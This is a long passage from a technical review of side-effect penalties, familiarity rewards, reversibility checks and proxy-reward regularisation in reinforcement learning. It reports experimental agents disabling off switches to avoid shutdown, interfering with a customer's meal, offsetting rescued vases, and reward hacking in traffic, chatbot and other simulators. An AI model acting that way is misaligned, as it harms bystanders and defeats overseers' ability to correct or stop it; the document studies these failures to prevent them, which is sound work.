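The agent that stood still in the maze is a modern example of an older puzzle in theories of the brain. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things perceive and act in ways that keep their surprise low. Free energy is never smaller than surprise and is easier to calculate. Critics objected that an animal following this principle should find a dark, empty room and stay there, since nothing there would surprise it. Animals don't do this, so the theory seems to be missing something.

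Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, answer the objection in a dialogue between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, argues that the objection confuses two quantities. One is H(s), the variety of an animal's sensations, which is lowest in the dark. The other is H(s|m), the average surprise of those sensations given the animal's model m of the world. This model includes the animal's body, its brain and whatever evolution and experience have led it to expect. An animal that expects food, light and company would find an empty room very surprising and would leave. Some cave-dwelling animals expect darkness, so they stay. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* makes the same argument and gives aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples of expectations that natural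 selection could supply.

Thornton, the information theorist, replies that this makes the principle compatible with almost any behaviour, because what an agent does depends on where its probabilities come from. He imagines four camera robots at a football match. All of them minimise surprise, and all see a pink blob in the corner of the picture, which is an elephant on the pitch. The first robot judges surprise by how light falls on solid objects, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second judges it by the statistics of the image alone and does nothing. The third expects every patch of the image to have texture, so it wanders off and finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands football, recognises the elephant, and flees.

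Friston answers that evolution or a robot designer will select, from all possible models, the one with the lowest average free energy in its environment. The philosopher Clark objects that somebody still has to specify the environment and the period over which to average. Similarly, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sees no clear reason why an agent without an independent source of goals wouldn't sit in the dark until it died.

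The reply doesn't apply to SMiRL, because its model begins each episode without expectations unless a researcher supplies some. The maze agent therefore has no reason to find standing still surprising. Furutanpey and Dustdar point out that Friston and his co-authors solve the problem with expectations that come from the organism's nature, which a reward without preferences lacks.

### When the expectations come from training data

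An agent whose reference is its training data has expectations, which give it some protection against seeking out an empty, dark room. If the data is a log of warehouse work that contains no such rooms, a robot would receive a very low reward for entering one. But the log may contain less extreme situations in which little happens, and the robot could still be rewarded for staying in those.

Suppose the logged robots spent 40% of their time at the charger and 10% in each of six aisles. A robot that parks at the charger permanently has an average surprise of −log 0.4, about 0.92. One that divides its time as the logged robots did averages 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 2.30, about 1.75. A robot rewarded only for familiarity should therefore stay parked. Average surprise is entropy plus divergence, as in the earlier equation, so an agent can lower it by reducing the variety of its own states even when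 this makes its behaviour less like the log. If the designer penalises only the divergence, the penalty for parking is still 0.92 but the penalty for copying the log's mixture is zero, so the robot goes back to the aisles. A large enough task reward could also get it moving.

Agents built on active inference, which turns Friston's theory into a method for choosing actions, make a similar correction. In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024) score an action by the expected surprise of its outcome under a distribution of preferences, minus the entropy of the agent's predicted next state. They note that preferences may be genetic, learned or given from outside, and that in an artificial agent they can encode the task. *Active Inference* (2026), which considers the approach as a way to study agency in AI systems, also treats preferences as prior probabilities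 over sensory states and keeps them separate from what the agent believes is true. *Math for AI safety* (2026) measures the surprise of predicted observations against the goal, not against the prediction.

A familiarity reward blurs this distinction by using a record of what happened in training as the standard for what ought to happen. In living things, the two are connected because, over many generations, animals with harmful expectations tended to die. No such process has filtered six months of warehouse logs, so they contain both useful regularities, such as robots staying upright, and accidental ones, such as the position of the shelves in March.

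The reply therefore deals with one side incentive by creating the conditions for another. Expectations stop the agent from shutting itself away because they penalise the unfamiliar room, but they also penalise a reorganised warehouse. Friston and colleagues list three ways to reduce surprise: act to change the sensations, revise the predictions, or change the model itself. Someone who arrives at an empty football ground can work out that the match is tomorrow. A robot with a frozen reference can also work out why its surroundings are unexpected, but its reward won't improve, because the score still comes from the old data. It can improve its reward only by acting to change what it senses.

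Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise would probably alter their surroundings to suit themselves, as organisms do in niche construction. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* applies the theory to niche construction and argues that creatures with the right kind of model will, through their actions, obtain the sensory evidence they expect. *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026) proposes that physical AI agents use expected surprise to choose actions that return them to their preferred states of the world. As with the warehouse robot, how safe that is depends on whether those states cover only the agent's own condition or the whole scene. So far this is only an argument from the form of the reward.

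### Whether avoiding surprise makes an agent cautious

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) tested fairly directly the original hope that familiarity would produce caution. It compared real mice with simulated agents in an arena where a robot predator patrols between the entrance and a reward. The mice got water at the goal and an unpleasant puff of air if the predator caught them, while the simulated agents got +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being caught. Both succeeded in at least 80% of runs. The mice waited near the entrance in about 28% of runs, but the standard agent headed straight for the goal and never waited.

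Han and colleagues added a surprise penalty based on SMiRL to make the agent more careful, but it didn't work. The agent's routes changed slightly, but it still didn't wait. The penalty also seemed to cancel some of the benefit of another technique that exaggerated the memory of being caught. They attribute the failure to the penalty applying to all changes of state alike, so that it can discourage moving from danger to safety just as it discourages moving from safety to danger.

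A penalty on the spread of the agent's value estimates across its possible actions, combined with the exaggerated memories, did produce waiting. The spread rises sharply when the predator appears, because some moves are then much worse than others. Agents trained this way waited in about 32% of runs and took an average of 13.9 steps to finish, close to the mice's 14.0 and about twice the standard agent's 7.1. This penalty depends on how much the agent's choice matters, which is closer to what people usually mean by caution than a penalty that depends on how unusual the scene looks.

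The negative result is an imperfect test of SMiRL. Fitting a full density model took too much computation, so Han and colleagues used the agent's prediction error instead. Unlike SMiRL, prediction error doesn't penalise a varied but predictable route, so their agent had less reason to stay in one place. Their printed formula would also reward surprise, but the text describes a penalty, so the sign is probably a misprint. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that an agent penalised for surprise will stop and look before it enters a dangerous place.

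The penalty is easier to target in language models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) takes RND, the novelty detector that Berseth and colleagues compared their method against, and turns its bonus into a penalty, much as Rezaeifar and colleagues did in offline learning. RND trains one network to copy the outputs of another, fixed network, and the copy is poor on inputs unlike those it has seen. The method applies the penalty when a system generates several answers and picks the one with the highest score, which may be an odd answer that the scoring model has overrated. The paper reports that the penalty can be effective against this kind of reward hacking. The penalty applies to the answer being chosen, and the system can't make an odd answer more familiar by changing anything outside the text, so it has little reason to interfere with its surroundings to avoid the penalty.

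## Gridworld tests of impact penalties and reversibility

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) built a small gridworld for *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* to test whether agents that lose reward for changing the world would leave other people's changes alone. It represents a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent crosses the room on an unrelated errand. Unlike the SMiRL experiments, this world includes another person. Some of the agents took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. These agents had no familiarity reward, but the penalty that caused this behaviour works in a similar way.

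### A baseline and a measure of distance

An impact measure subtracts a penalty from the task reward at every step:

r − λ d(s; b)

Here r is the task reward, s is the current state, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s has moved from b, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues treat b and d as separate choices and show that each can cause a different kind of bad behaviour.

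The gridworld tests compare three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. "Doing nothing" means taking a null action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

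The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it falls off the end, the broken vase has become part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore take the world where the agent acted and the world where it did nothing, run both forward with the agent idle, and compare them at every later step.

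Two of their three distance measures depend on reachability:

R(x; y) = max E[ γᴺ ]

N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y, and the maximum runs over all policies. With γ equal to 1, R is the agent's best chance of ever getting there. With γ below 1, slow routes count for less. The measures are:

unreachability: d = 1 − R(s; b)

relative reachability: d = average over all states x of max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

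attainable utility: d = average over reward functions i of | Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s) |

Unreachability is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Relative reachability counts the states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now. Attainable utility uses a list of other reward functions, where Vᵢ(s) is the most reward the agent could get from state s if function i were its goal. None of these functions needs to resemble the designer's true aims. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that as few as five were enough.

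Suppose a room has two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. The room has four possible states: both vases whole, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. The agent can reach all four from the baseline, where both are whole. After breaking the left vase, it can reach only two. The relative reachability penalty is the share of states it can no longer reach, which is 0.5. After breaking both, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 0.75. The unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases because the agent can't return to the baseline, so an agent under this penalty has no reason to spare the second vase once it has broken the first.

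### Sushi, Vase and Box

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents in three worlds and scored them from 0, for the unwanted behaviour, to 1, for the best possible behaviour. The agents never saw this score. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), the collection that Box comes from, had already separated the reward an agent sees from a hidden performance score in the same way. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300, kept the one with the best hidden score, and averaged the results over 20 training runs. A score of 0 therefore means that the penalty failed at every weight they tried.

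| World | Unwanted behaviour | Score without a penalty | Penalties that produced the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish off the belt | 0.8 | Starting-state baseline with relative reachability or attainable utility |
| Vase | Rescues a vase, then puts it back on the belt to break | 0.98 | Inaction baseline with most distance measures |
| Box | Pushes a box into a corner for good | 0 | Unreachability with every baseline |

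In Sushi, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, which it can do just as quickly whether or not it disturbs the dish. Without a penalty, it usually left the dish alone. Adding relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline lowered the score from 0.8 to 0, because the penalty gave the agent a reason to take the dish away. Once the customer has eaten, the agent can't reach any state that includes the dish, and this baseline penalizes that loss. Taking the dish away keeps those states reachable. With either inaction baseline, the customer also eats in the comparison world, and the agents behaved almost perfectly.

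The penalty protects only the agent's own options, and the customer loses a meal so that the agent can keep access to a plate. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out the same limitation in later methods of this kind.

Because the two routes were equally long, even a tiny penalty could decide between them, so the result shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength. In a later version of the gridworld, the route past the dish was longer, and an agent rewarded for keeping its options open still interfered in every episode.

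When Krakovna and colleagues paired the starting-state baseline with unreachability, it did no harm in Sushi, but only because the belt has already moved the dish and the agent can't restore the starting state. The penalty is therefore at its maximum of 1 at every step, and a constant penalty can't influence the agent's choices. If the agent could still restore the starting state until the customer picked up the dish, the penalty would jump at that moment, and the agent would have a reason to prevent it. A familiarity reward could become constant in the same way if the designer put a lower limit on log p(s), so that all very strange scenes scored alike. A robot in a building far below the limit would then gain nothing by restoring the old layout, but a robot that could still stop the construction work would have a reason to do so.

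In Vase, a similar belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. Under the inaction baseline, the vase breaks in the comparison world, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation at every remaining step. Several agents took the vase off, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

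The penalty for a reversible change depends on the distance measure. With γ at 0.99, unreachability gives a penalty of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05, per step for an object that the agent needs five steps to put back. When γ is 1 and the measure counts only losses of reachability, lifting the vase incurs no penalty, and agents with this measure left it safe. The stepwise baseline prevented offsetting with every measure, because it penalizes each action only once, when the agent takes it.

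In the Box gridworld, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can push it back. Pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, however, so the agent can't restore the exact starting state after either push. The unreachability penalty is therefore 1 on both routes, and the agent takes the short one. Relative reachability and attainable utility both penalize the corner push more, and agents with those penalties scored close to 1.

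A hard floor on familiarity, like the one Kang and colleagues use, may have the same weakness. If a robot can't do its task without going below the floor, the floor gives it no reason to prefer a slightly strange state to a very strange one. The plain penalty −log p(s) keeps growing as states become less likely, but it measures a state's rarity, which can be quite different from how much damage the agent has done.

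### The off switch

Krakovna and colleagues also used a world from Turner and colleagues in which the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless it disables its off switch. Agents left the switch alone under every starting-state penalty, probably because disabling it is irreversible. With the inaction baseline, they disabled it if the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility and counted only losses. They left it alone if the penalty counted gains as well, or if it used unreachability.

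In the comparison world, the agent is off and can't reach or earn anything. Relative to that world, an agent that stays on has only gained abilities, so a penalty on losses doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues therefore counted both gains and losses in the penalty, so that avoiding correction would be penalised. This can also make useful changes harder to achieve. *Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), describes how an agent can also get round a penalty on its own growing power by building a second agent that the penalty doesn't cover.

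Turner and colleagues' simplest agent disabled the switch even though its penalty counted gains. The penalty compared disabling the switch now with idling for one step, after which the agent could still disable it. If a reward function pays 1 for every step the agent stays on and γ is 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 and idling for one step first is worth 249, so the penalty was only 1. If the comparison had run until the agent was shut down, the penalty would have been about 250. An agent with a short-sighted penalty can therefore avoid being switched off by acting while one idle step would still leave it a way to escape.

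Whether an agent interferes with being interrupted also depends on how the world represents interruption. The agents that disabled the switch under the inaction baseline didn't do the equivalent in Leike and colleagues' off-switch world, where an interrupted agent has to stay in place until the episode ends. None of these experiments tested a familiarity reward.

### Familiarity compared with the starting state

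Under a familiarity reward, the agent is penalized for a change no matter who made it, which is the same feature that caused the interference in Sushi. Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline depends on an assumption about how the world came to be well arranged. Using the starting state as the baseline means assuming that someone had arranged the world properly before the agent began. Using a familiarity reward similarly means assuming that things were in order while the company was recording its log. Naiff and Goel set the starting-state baseline aside because it would keep the world more stagnant than seems desirable.

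However, a reference distribution can include many states, some of them from after a change. Suppose a restaurant's cameras recorded whole evenings, and in the late-evening moments the customer has eaten the dish 90% of the time and someone has taken it off the belt 1% of the time. An agent scored against these moments gets log 0.9, about −0.1, per step if it lets the customer eat, and log 0.01, about −4.6, if it takes the dish, so it loses about 4.5 per step by interfering. The starting-state baseline would still favour taking the dish, because it compares every state with the moment before dinner.

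If the company recorded only the half-hour before opening, eaten dishes might appear in 0.1% of the data and dishes off the belt in 1%. Letting the customer eat would then score −6.9, and the agent would gain about 2.3 per step by interfering. Only the recording hours differ between the two cases.

A familiarity reward should therefore tolerate changes that happen regularly and penalise those that have never happened before. A long enough log will include meals, deliveries and shift changes, but it won't include a new shelving layout, however good the reasons for it, unless the designer refits the reference as SMiRL does. The reward is therefore less intrusive than a starting-state baseline when changes are routine, but it gives little protection when people reform something. It can even penalise an agent when a usual change fails to happen, such as when the belt is full at closing time but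 was empty at the end of every recorded evening.

The two also measure different things. A familiarity reward penalizes a robot for every step it spends in an unfamiliar storeroom, while relative reachability with γ equal to 1 doesn't penalize the visit if the robot can leave again.

### Whether the agent can go back

Methods based on reversibility let an agent enter unfamiliar situations as long as it can return. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes one such method, designed mainly to save people from having to reset robots between practice attempts. The agent learns a forward policy that does the task and a reset policy that then brings everything back to the start. The reset policy's reward is high in states where the agent is likely to start, so it rewards familiarity, measured against the starting states.

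Before each forward action, the agent checks the reset policy's value estimate for it. If the estimate is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over instead. When the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the probability of getting back. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing the agent's progress on the task. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the method eventually earned as much reward as ordinary training, with half the manual resets. A simulated cheetah running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and earned more reward.

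The forward policy gets no reward for being in familiar places. It can enter a place it has never seen and stay there, as long as the agent estimates that it can get back. The agent learns to make that estimate from experience, so it can recognise a danger only after visiting it or something like it. Eysenbach and colleagues also note that their method treats all manual resets as equally bad, even though breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

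Krakovna and colleagues group reset policies with the starting-state baseline. In the puck task, the reset reward depends on how far the puck is from where it started, so the agent learns to push it back. A warehouse robot that returns a shelf to its old place would be doing the same thing. This is harmless for the puck because the robot moved it in the first place, but the reward doesn't depend on who moved it.

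*There Is No Turning Back*, by Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), estimates reversibility without training a reset policy. It defines the reversibility of an action as the best chance, over all policies, of returning to the state where the agent took it. This is hard to calculate, so the method uses the order of events as a substitute:

1. Take two observations from the same recorded run, no more than a set number of steps apart.
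2. Shuffle them.
3. Train a network to predict which came first.
4. If the network is very confident about the order, treat the change between them as irreversible.

A spoiled lawn always comes after a green one, but a robot can be on the left of a room before or after it is on the right. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that, with an exact estimator, an action's score is at least half the chance that the policy that produced the recordings returns to the earlier state, so a score of 0.05 means a chance of at most 10%. Under some conditions, a low score also means that no policy could return quickly.

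They used the estimate as a penalty and as a veto. In a world called Turf, where walking on grass spoils it, the veto was learned from recordings of an agent moving at random. A new agent then learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass, even during training, although it learned more slowly. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where a bad push can make a level unsolvable, an agent with the penalty learned to solve all 1,000 test levels. In both worlds, nothing changes unless the agent acts.

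The method can confuse an untravelled route with an impossible one. If the recordings always show the agent in one room before another, the network may classify the move as irreversible, even though the door is open. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by using agents that keep changing and act partly at random. If the data were six months of logs from operators who follow a fixed routine, estimated reversibility might mostly measure familiarity. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the limited time window can hide long routes back, and that a single threshold works poorly across varied environments. It replaces the network with a running estimate of how often the agent returns within a chosen number of steps.

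Applied to the warehouse robot, the two ideas give four kinds of action:

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Driving down the main aisle | Loading a parcel onto a departing lorry |
| Unfamiliar | Exploring an empty storeroom that isn't in the log | Driving into deep water that ruins the motors |

A familiarity reward discourages the unfamiliar actions in the bottom row, and a reversibility penalty discourages the irreversible ones in the right-hand column. Both discourage the water action, and neither discourages the aisle action. Penalising everything irreversible would also discourage the robot from loading parcels onto the lorry, which is its job. A familiarity reward would discourage the storeroom action even though it can be undone.

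Familiar actions can still do permanent damage. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies language-model agents in worlds where reading something can remove a change the agent needs, and the agent cannot undo this during the episode. Reading is one of an agent's most routine actions, so a familiarity reward would probably not discourage it.

A familiarity reward discourages a robot from pressing its emergency stop if no operator did so in the log, even though its designers want to keep that action available. A penalty on irreversible actions would discourage it too. The robot can't restart itself afterwards, so the action is irreversible by Grinsztajn and colleagues' definition, although a person can undo it in seconds.

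Who can undo an action is now a practical question for agents that edit files and databases. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration: the system recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can write it back without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. They classified 536 tools on a five-level reversibility scale. When one of them reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original labels, and most of the others put the tool in a less reversible class. People who want agents to avoid irreversible actions may therefore disagree about which actions those are.

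Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when an agent undoes its edit to a file that someone else has since edited. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file recovered the original exactly but erased the other person's work. A merge that compared the versions preserved that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file for someone to sort out when they overlapped. Deleting a database table that the agent had created could also remove a row that someone else had since added, yet leave the database looking just as it did at the start. Both the whole-file restoration and the table deletion would score perfectly against a starting-state baseline.

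A check on irreversible actions can still be useful if it prompts the agent to ask before acting. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examined language-model agents that undo correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. One remedy blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time, and it reduced over-correction by about 72%. The agents still often accepted the false accusation, but the check prevented much of the damage. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that better planning can't make a completed action easier to undo, and that designers have to build tools whose effects are easier to reverse.

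### What counts as doing nothing

The inaction baselines solved the Sushi problem by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the agent. Outside a gridworld, this can be hard to work out. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where the car crashes if the agent stops acting at any point. Under a stepwise baseline, the agent could spill coffee all over the car without a penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), adds that the ordinary inaction baseline also fails if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

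One answer is a better default, such as following the road, but such a default is difficult to define for tasks in general. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related idea from a blog post by Kosoy, in which the reference is an agent that always delegates to a human. For the car, this would be a better reference than an idle agent, provided a human is ready to drive.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) replies that the baseline is only meant to represent what happens by default and doesn't have to be safe. Bad outcomes of inaction aren't the agent's doing, so they don't count as its side effects. This is convincing for the sushi customer but less so for the car, because an agent that has accepted control of a car is responsible for what happens when it stops steering.

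Their paper also formally defines interference. A safety reward added to the task reward creates an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more than the baseline policy. A familiarity reward avoids this incentive only if doing nothing already keeps the agent in the most familiar conditions it can obtain. The definition is broad enough to include a robot driving back to a familiar aisle, which harms nobody, but it also covers the robot that blocks the work crew.

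The method in the paper rewards an agent for being able to complete some other task afterwards, which it draws at random from a set of possible goals. On its own, this reward produces interference. Suppose a dish will be eaten unless the agent holds on to it, and future tasks need it either uneaten or eaten. Holding it keeps both possibilities open. In this two-state case, interference pays whenever

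F(uneaten) > (1 − γ) F(eaten)

where F is the probability of each kind of future task. With γ at 0.99, the agent should hold the dish if tasks that need it uneaten are more than a hundredth as likely as those that need it eaten.

To remove the incentive, the method adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy. The real agent gets credit for a future task only if both agents could complete it, and the credit is γ raised to the number of steps the slower agent needs. If the customer would have eaten the dish by default, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the real agent gets no credit for keeping the dish. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, with the reference agent added, no policy gets more of the extra reward than doing nothing in a deterministic world.

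In the Sushi test, the method interfered once per episode without a baseline and never with one. Neither version caused side effects in Vase, Box or a puzzle with two boxes and two coins. These results required exact calculations, which ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. With a neural network approximating the values, adding the baseline cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 cases per episode. The method still caused 0.22 side effects per episode in Box and 1.04 in the three-box puzzle, where an agent without the method caused 3.

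This method measures the baseline from the beginning of the episode, which allows offsetting. The 2020 paper defends that choice with the example of an agent that opens a front door to go shopping. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for opening the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome under that baseline, so the agent has no reason to go back and shut the door. A baseline from the start of the episode gives it a reason to do so, but may also give it a reason to return a rescued vase to the conveyor belt.

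Krakovna and colleagues suggest preventing the harmful kind of offsetting by giving the agent the task reward for as long as the result lasts, for example at every step that the vase is safe. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to avoid being switched off, because it continues to receive reward after the job is done. Some tasks also have no clear finished state. Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

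Impact penalties are also hard to apply in chaotic worlds. A robot that crosses a room moves some air, which may change the weather weeks later. If impact is measured against one exact alternative history, everything the robot does has an enormous impact. Lindner and colleagues expect a strong penalty to stop such an agent from acting at all, and a weak one to allow real damage. Describing the world more coarsely helps only partly, because even a coarse description would include the changed weather. They recommend that the penalty measure how much the agent's actions change the probability of each outcome, averaged over every disturbance it doesn't control. Naiff and Goel similarly suggest counting only effects that the agent could predict.

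A familiarity reward mostly avoids this difficulty because it compares the world with the conditions in a log, rather than with a single alternative history. If the log contains both rainy and dry days, neither counts as a deviation.

But averaging causes problems when other people act unpredictably. In an example from the 2020 paper, someone enters a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't prevent this when it would happen, and it shouldn't break the vase when the person wouldn't. If the penalty compares only overall probabilities, an agent could protect the vase from the person and then break it itself 10% of the time without changing the overall probability. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose comparing the agent with the baseline under the same random events, by fixing the seed of the simulator's random number generator. They acknowledge that it's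 unclear how to do this outside a simulation. Lindner and colleagues' proposal averages over random events instead of fixing them, so a method for the real world would have to decide which events to fix and which to average over.

Recent methods still compare the agent's action with a default action, which the designer chooses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents, replacing the reward functions with scores from several overseers and adjusting the penalty's weight as failures occur. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes the rate of harm relative to a reference action, which designers can specify in advance or take from a baseline policy. For the car on the winding road, a policy that already drives acceptably would be a far better reference than letting go of the wheel.

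## Keeping a policy close to a trusted policy's states in traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues used a reference of this kind in a simulator where a few autonomous cars join a motorway among human drivers. Their reference policy drives roughly as people do. The designer wants short journeys, but the cars' reward is the average speed of all vehicles. Trained on that reward alone, a car learned to stop on the slip road and stay there. The drivers behind it waited indefinitely, but the traffic already on the motorway sped up, which raised the average. A penalty for departing from the reference policy's usual states and actions prevented this. The experiments also cover lockdowns and insulin doses, and they are the strongest evidence so far that staying close to familiar states protects against a flawed reward. The researchers also provide a mathematical guarantee.

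### A proxy that works until an agent optimises it

A proxy is a reward that only approximates what the designer wants, as average speed does here. Laidlaw and colleagues judge a proxy by how well it tracks the true reward under a base policy, which is the trusted policy that serves as the reference. Take every state-action pair the base policy visits, and work out both rewards for it. Then standardise each reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With x for the standardised proxy and y for the standardised true reward, the proxy is r-correlated if

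r = E₀[ x y ] > 0

where E₀ is the average over the base policy's occupancy measure. (In this section r is a correlation and not a reward.) If r is 1, the two rewards rise and fall together exactly, and if r is close to 0, the proxy carries almost no information about the true reward.

In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter journeys, so speed is a correlated proxy. The definition puts no limit on how wrong the proxy can be in situations the base policy never encounters. A car parked on a slip road is close to such a situation, because people hardly ever park there. Reward hacking then means that a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

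### How much true reward a policy can lose

The guarantee compares a new policy π with the base policy π₀. Let J be a policy's average reward per step, with later steps discounted, and let σ be the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy. The gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is

G = [ J(π) − J(π₀) ] / σ

with J and σ both calculated from the true reward. Write g for the same quantity calculated from the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

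G ≥ [ g − √((1 − r²) χ²) ] / r

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures over states and actions. For example, if the base policy spends 1% of its time in some state, a new policy that spends 11% of its time there has a χ² of about 1, and one that spends 21% has a χ² of about 4.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation, so g is 1. The square root of 1 − r² is 0.6. With a divergence of 1, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. With a divergence of 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the policy could be worse than the base policy, but by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation. The bound reaches zero at a divergence of about 2.8, and above that it no longer guarantees an improvement.

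The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain is x − r y. Under the base policy, its average is 0 and its variance is 1 − r². When a policy diverges from the base policy by χ², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in the average of any quantity with variance v to √(v χ²). The average of x − r y under the new policy is g − r G, so g − r G can't exceed √((1 − r²) χ²), and rearranging gives the bound. The proxy can therefore mislead the agent only by a limited amount if the agent stays close to the base policy. The same inequality applied to x alone shows that a proxy gain of 1 needs a divergence of at least 1, so the guarantee of 0.5 above is the best case.

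Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tightened the bound by working out the worst true reward that would still have correlation r with the proxy:

G ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²)

In the example, the guaranteed gain at a divergence of 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8. At a divergence of 4, the two bounds are almost equal, at −0.24 and −0.25. The difference χ² − g² is the part of the policy's movement that the proxy gain doesn't account for, and a loss can go undetected only in this part.

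Neither bound guarantees that an agent can improve. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a small environment in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, yet their bound never rises above zero. An agent that maximised the bound there would have no reason to leave the base policy, so it would avoid reward hacking but learn nothing useful.

### Training with the penalty

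Maximising the right-hand side of the first bound amounts to maximising the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). A better proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty. The divergence is hard to calculate directly, so the training method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, estimates it as it goes:

1. Run the current policy and the base policy in the simulator.
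2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell which policy produced each state-action pair. Its output estimates how much more often the current policy visits that pair.
3. Reduce the reward for pairs that the current policy visits too often, and raise it for those it visits too seldom.
4. Update the policy with this adjusted reward, and start again.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in the traffic simulator and three other simulated environments. In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In the insulin simulator, the agent chooses doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy prioritizes the cost of treatment over health. In a tomato-watering gridworld, standing in a sprinkler makes every plant look watered. They also trained a chatbot on the scores of a small reward model, using a larger and more reliable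 model as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. All the penalties shown use the chi-squared divergence.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
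| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| Penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its base policy. With a penalty on states and actions, all four agents outside the chatbot task did better than their base policies. In the traffic and insulin simulators, this penalty closed more than four fifths of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator it closed only about a tenth, so there it prevented the large drop in performance, but the agent learned little about good lockdown policy.

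The type of divergence mattered for the chatbot. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the standard choice in that field, one of the five runs still hacked its reward, and another model preferred that run's answers to the base model's only 12% of the time. With the chi-squared penalty, the worst run won 52% of the comparisons.

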